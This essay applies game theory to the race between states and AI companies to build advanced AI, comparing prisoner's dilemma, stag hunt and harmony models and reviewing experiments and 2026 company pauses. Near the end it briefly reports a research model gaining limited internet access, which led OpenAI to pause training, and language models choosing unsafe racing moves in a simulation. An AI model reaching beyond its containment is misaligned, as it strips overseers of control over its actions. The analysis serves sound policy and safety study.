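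Let m be the probability that a misaligned AI built by the loser causes doom even though the winner's AI is aligned. Assume also that the two AIs fail independently, each with probability q. When both sides race, the probability of doom rises from q to q + (1 − q)qm. The additional danger, multiplied by D, has to outweigh the (1 − q)W that a player would gain on average by joining the race. The factor (1 − q) cancels out, so harmony begins at

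q = W/(mD)

With D = 9W, this is about 11% if m = 1 and about 22% if m = 0.5. If m is below 1/9, there is no harmony zone. The stag hunt threshold remains 10%, because a lone racer's prospects haven't changed. If m = 1, the stag hunt therefore covers only the range from 10% to 11%. The harmony game above it is always No Conflict, so a government that cares mainly about its lead may race anyway.

The size of the harmony zone depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides' risks are independent. Papenhausen compares the AI race to the wartime fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that this was very unlikely, but if the risk had been high enough, building the bomb would have been a stag hunt. The two sides' risks would have been almost perfectly correlated, because if one bomb didn't ignite the atmosphere, a second bomb of the same kind wouldn't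 either. The risks could be similarly correlated if rivals train their AIs with similar methods. If the loser's AI is aligned whenever the winner's is, it adds no danger, and the harmony zone disappears again. The zone grows if the loser is more careless than the winner.

A second racer can also add danger by making both sides hurry. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, expecting to be more careful than Bob, who might sprint too. She wrote that the game depends partly on how much the danger rises when more parties speed up.

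This can lead to harmony, but only if a lone racer already faces a high enough risk of doom. Suppose again that D = 9W. If the probability of doom is 15% with one racer and 30% with two, pausing is dominant. If it is 5% with one racer and 20% with two, pausing is still the best reply to a rival who races, but racing is the best reply to a rival who pauses. The game is then chicken, because each side wants to build alone, slowly and carefully, while the other stays out. Haste makes a contested race worse for both sides, but they still have a conflict over who goes first.

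Grace's 2022 essay includes a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts everything into speed and has a 5% chance of causing a bad outcome even with a well-aligned AI. Half of any safety work also benefits the opponent. Putting everything into safety leaves a player no chance of finishing first, but it is still the best choice in the model because it takes the opponent halfway to full safety. Pausing can therefore be the best reply to a racer even when doom is unlikely. In a harmony game, pausing would also have to be the best reply to a careful opponent, which the example doesn't cover.

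### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Project*, he argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive in a war. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage that Papenhausen quotes. He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand that falling months behind could leave it behind for good.

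A decisive prize increases W, which raises T and lowers S. If doom is only 3 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 9 times, the threshold for the stag hunt rises from 10% to 25%. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest here, because the same evidence could convince a government both that q is high and that W is enormous. Greater awareness of AI therefore wouldn't necessarily make racing less attractive.

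Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before the race is over, which lowers the payoff from racing even if the AI is aligned. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, W is smaller. The winner might also be less able to stop a loser's misaligned AI, so m could be larger. Both changes make harmony more likely.

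The commentator Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen also quotes, is more concerned about the side that pauses. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but Ash argues that people worried about AI safety see building superintelligence and using it as the same act. A side that pauses has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds in secret and succeeds. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

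Papenhausen's reply starts with a model of nuclear war in which R = 0, T = −2, P = −4 and S = −5. Retaliation makes T negative, so neither side wants to strike first if it expects the other to hold back. But a first strike destroys some of the enemy's weapons, so a side that expects an attack prefers to strike. These preferences make the game a stag hunt. It would be a harmony game if a first strike couldn't weaken the other side's ability to retaliate at all. In the AI race, the risk that a builder loses control of its own AI takes the place of retaliation and makes T negative. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

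If the loser gets no second chance, as Ash argues, S is lower. Papenhausen observes that the size of the loser's loss doesn't appear in the threshold W/(W + D), so even a terrible loss can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Ash is therefore wrong about the threshold, but right that a fear of losing makes agreement harder, because a larger loss makes pausing riskier. With D = 9W and a 20% probability of doom, a player who would lose W if the rival won needs to be 44% confident that the rival will pause, while a player who would lose 3W needs to be 62% confident.

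Aschenbrenner and Ash also doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty, but weak enforcement does not by itself change the payoffs. It would defeat a treaty in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt the difficulty is verifying that the other side is complying, and in a harmony game neither side has a reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner combines two objections when he says that the incentive to break out of a treaty is too great, and so is the fear that others will. The incentive exists only if T is above R, but the fear can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, where neither side has that incentive.

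Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That could be true in a stag hunt or a harmony game, but holding back alone is rational only in a harmony game.

Aschenbrenner's account of safety partly supports the other side. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, he writes that a tight race is the most dangerous kind because fear drives both sides to abandon caution. He wants democratic countries to keep a "healthy lead" so that they have time to be careful. If a tight race adds enough danger, the best reply to a racer is to pause, as in harmony or chicken. His plan fits chicken best, with one side going ahead carefully and the other staying behind. But China would prefer to be the side that goes ahead, and nothing in the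 payoffs gives it a reason to be the one that stays behind.

### When neither side wants a pause

The race can also be a deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing together to pausing together. Papenhausen notes that this happens at low probabilities of doom if the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing. Suppose the harm from losing is only W/2, perhaps because the winner shares many of the loser's values, and D is still 9W. Then an even chance of winning or losing is worth W/4 on average, and both sides prefer a race to a pause if the probability of doom is below about 2.7%. Between about 2.7% and 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

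One side can also prefer a race to a pause when the other does not. If the gain from winning again equals the loss from losing, but one side has a 75% chance of finishing first, that side prefers a race when the risk of doom is below about 5%. It would then gain nothing from an agreement to pause, though its rival would still want one. The threshold for the stag hunt stays the same, because it depends only on what happens to a side that races while its rival pauses.

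### Racing without a reason to race

Companies and governments are building AI as fast as they can, and many of them say they are in a race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that neither fact settles which game they are in. Chess champions could play their best chess at an event where every prize is for checkers, and their strategy would be a mistake. People use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Grace says both justifications hold only if racing is in the racers' interest.

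She compares this to a group of cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull theirs in doesn't give a city a reason to want the biggest horse in its own square.

Taken literally, the image also describes a different game from the models above, because soldiers hidden in one city's horse attack only that city. Suppose a city that pulls in a horse loses D with probability q, while a city that refuses one can lose only W, and only if its rival's horse contains treasure. If two treasures cancel out and a city gains nothing from its rival's fall, then S = −(1 − q)W and P = −qD. S rises above P at q = W/(W + D), the same point at which R rises above T, so the prisoner's dilemma turns directly into a harmony game with no stag hunt in between. If D = 9W, this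 happens at q = 10%. When one side's AI can destroy both sides, however, a side that pauses is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it has much less reason to pause alone.

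## Models of states and firms, and what their conduct suggests

The models of Grace and Papenhausen assume that two equal sides each choose once and that a side that pauses cannot win. Other models from 2025 and 2026 drop one or more of these assumptions, which changes where the harmony zone begins and sometimes whether it exists.

### Two states with unequal capabilities

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a state can have a selfish reason to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and one of them always wins. If the winner paused, its AI is safe. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and the loser of a race that ends safely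 gets 1 − W.

The winner depends on the capability gap between the states and on a variable σ, which measures the role of luck. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state wins however large σ is. Racing against a rival who pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5 when σ = 0.1, but only doubles them when σ = 0.2.

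Let L be the probability that a state loses when both make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1

A state that expects its rival to race should pause if

C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)L − 1

For equal states, L is 1/2. If W is also 1, the thresholds are:

| Game | C when σ = 0.1 | C when σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: racing is dominant | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 |
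| Stag hunt: both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Harmony game: pausing is dominant | Above 8.9 | Above 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth, Subversion, the leading state pauses while the lagging one races. Preemption covers every case in which a race is the only stable outcome, so it is broader than the prisoner's dilemma.

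The harmony zone exists because a state that pauses can still win. Suppose σ = 0.1 and both states race. The probability of catastrophe is 15%, and each state has a 42.5% chance of a safe win. If one of them pauses instead, it wins 18% of the time, always safely, so the probability of catastrophe falls to 12.3%. The pausing state gives up more than half its chance of a safe win to reduce the risk by less than three percentage points. This is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Even then, the resulting game is No Conflict, so a state that cares enough about its lead may still race.

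A "pause" in this model is therefore slow and careful development. When both states pause, one still builds superintelligence and gains the advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues set out to defend. If a pausing state stopped work altogether, a lone racer would always win, and the probability of catastrophe would be 15% whether one state raced or both did. The harmony zone would then disappear, as it does in Papenhausen's model when a second racer adds no danger.

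The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Raising it makes an agreement easier to keep in this model but pausing alone much harder to justify, because the same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. If the risk were 30%, with σ still at 0.1, the stag hunt would begin at C = 0.6, but the harmony game would not begin until C reached about 21.

Unequal states can be playing different games. Suppose, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, that one state is ahead by 0.2, so it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice.

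| C | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race, or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At C = 2 the leader has the payoffs of a harmony game and the laggard those of a prisoner's dilemma. The leader pauses because it still wins 62% of the time against a racing laggard, and the added danger of racing outweighs the gain. At C = 5 the laggard has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and it pauses because it knows the leader will. With a clear lead, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium from C = 3.6 upwards, compared with 8.9 between equals. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, provided the leader uses it to slow down.

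Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not necessarily a rise in C, which measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to a safe win. Governments that take AI more seriously may also value winning more.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets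 B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below 1/2. The expected payoffs are:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

A player gains by accelerating against a baseline rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 1.2 and a stag hunt if c is above it.

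No cost, however large, turns this stag hunt into a harmony game. S and P both include the full cost c, so it cancels out when a country chooses its response to a rival that accelerates. The only effect of keeping to the baseline is then to lower the country's chance of finishing first. Abraham and colleagues list a cost that rises when both countries accelerate as a possible extension. If that extra cost were also above 1.2 in the example, keeping to the baseline would be the dominant strategy.

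The paper's appendix mentions a game in which the baseline is the only equilibrium and the best outcome for both countries, but says that it requires x to be above 1/2, so that going slower makes a country more likely to finish first. The payoffs can also produce this game when x is below 1/2. If B is larger than A, coming second is better than coming first, and the baseline is then the best reply to acceleration. With A = 4, B = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 5, the payoffs are R = 7, S = 3.2, P = 2 and T = 0.8, which is the Peace order. The appendix suggests that B would typically exceed A when x is above 1/2, but a country that wants to come second would then have a reason to accelerate, because going slower would make it more likely to finish first.

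A second version of the model has many rounds, and in each one AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Until it arrives, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. The baseline can be dominant even if winning is valuable, because careful development may earn more in the meantime. With the payoffs of the first example and p = 0.9, a country facing an accelerating rival does better at the baseline if this earns it at least 0.14 more per round. The baseline must also be the better choice against a careful rival, which is easy to satisfy if c is large. Expecting AGI to be far off therefore favours harmony, but only if caution is commercially profitable. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that the accumulation of shared risks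 could create conditions for cooperation.

### Firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

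If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, since its rival keeps advancing. These two numbers are the boundaries between three regions. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the regions are:

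| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Closest 2x2 game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Harmony |

Fudenberg and Koh do not themselves compare their model with 2x2 games. At low hazard, racing is the only equilibrium, as defection is in a prisoner's dilemma, but both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would gain from an agreement to pace. The dilemma is absent because each firm sees the other speed up and responds at once, so neither can earn the temptation payoff for more than an instant.

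At high hazard, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, which loosely resembles a harmony game. But pacing is not a dominant action at every moment. A leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety may keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. The resemblance is also limited because "pacing only" refers to a comparison of two patterns of play, and Fudenberg and Koh don't rule out every other equilibrium.

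Pacing is more attractive to firms when safety research is faster, because they then give up less growth by keeping level with it. It is also more attractive to patient firms, because the worst risks of a race come later. In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would have more reason to pace.

The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms can hide their progress. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Suppose the discount rate is 3, the other numbers are as above, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Firms can then sustain pacing if the delay is at most about 0.2 units of time at a hazard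 of 0.7, or about 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9. With longer delays, both would still prefer pacing to a race, but each would gain by cheating. Above a hazard of 1, firms can sustain pacing with any delay because a firm that expects its rival to race still has a reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal models. This would help most when the hazard is moderate, because firms want to race when it is low and don't need to catch each other cheating when it is high.

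### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests how people behave when each round of a race is a deadlock. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners also risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

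The setback changes the game. If each player chooses either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, and m is the maximum risk, the payoffs for the whole race are R = 59, S = 5.4, T = 121.6(1 − m) and P = 68(1 − m).

| Maximum risk | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock |
| 13% to 52% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 52% to 92% | Stag hunt |
| Above 92% | Harmony game |

The three treatments were therefore one deadlock and two stag hunts, which differ greatly in how much trust they require. In the 60% treatment, always choosing Safe is the better of the two plans only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. In the 90% treatment, the threshold is 3%.

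Yet participants chose Unsafe about equally often in both, in 56% of decisions after the first round, compared with 64% when the maximum risk was 10%. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. But a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, although this depended on their own choice in the previous round. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test.

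Copying the rival makes sense in a stag hunt but would be pointless in a harmony game. But the two-plan table leaves out less risky ways to win. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats an always-Safe rival by half a step, and in a nine-round race the setback risk is only about 10% even at the highest maximum, 90%. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments once players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. At the 90% maximum, the only equilibrium among the four strategies studied is to start Safe and then copy the rival. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe from AI could affect both sides.

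In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

| Model | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models followed different rules, which these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as it should to maximize its payoff if both sides play alike. GPT-5-nano mostly played Safe at every risk level. People varied more than any one model did, so although GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, it didn't necessarily play like a person.

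It is also unclear how well such models understand the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Telling a model to act as a highly risk-tolerant executive instead of a highly cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. An AI agent that races in such a simulation may therefore be following its prompt rather than responding to the payoffs.

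### What the companies have done

In a harmony game, a company would slow down regardless of what its rivals did, so it would need no agreement. In a stag hunt, a company that doubted its rivals would slow down would keep racing, but offer to slow down if they did too. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 has elements of both.

In August OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must now halt a training run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. None of these measures depends on what rivals do, and Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation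 of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

OpenAI's leaders have also asked for joint restraint. In a September essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI labs could not safely continue "at maximum speed for much longer" (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to pace frontier AI development, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon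 supported the idea.

The pauses are weak evidence of a harmony game. The September pause followed a failure in OpenAI's own containment, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also stop to repair a fault that could bring lawsuits or drive customers away. OpenAI also lost little of its competitive position by pausing for twelve days.

Calls for agreed limits fit a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a race. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, and players in a prisoner's dilemma need such enforcement to sustain restraint. If the calls are sincere, they are mainly evidence against deadlock. They may not be entirely sincere, since critics have warned that government limits on AI could protect established companies from competition.

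Conduct also depends on how likely a company thinks doom is. In Papenhausen's model, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company that puts the probability at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 20% sees a stag hunt. The two could act differently even if they valued every outcome identically. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended within two weeks. A pause that continued while rivals visibly overtook the company would be much better evidence that it sees restraint as its best choice.
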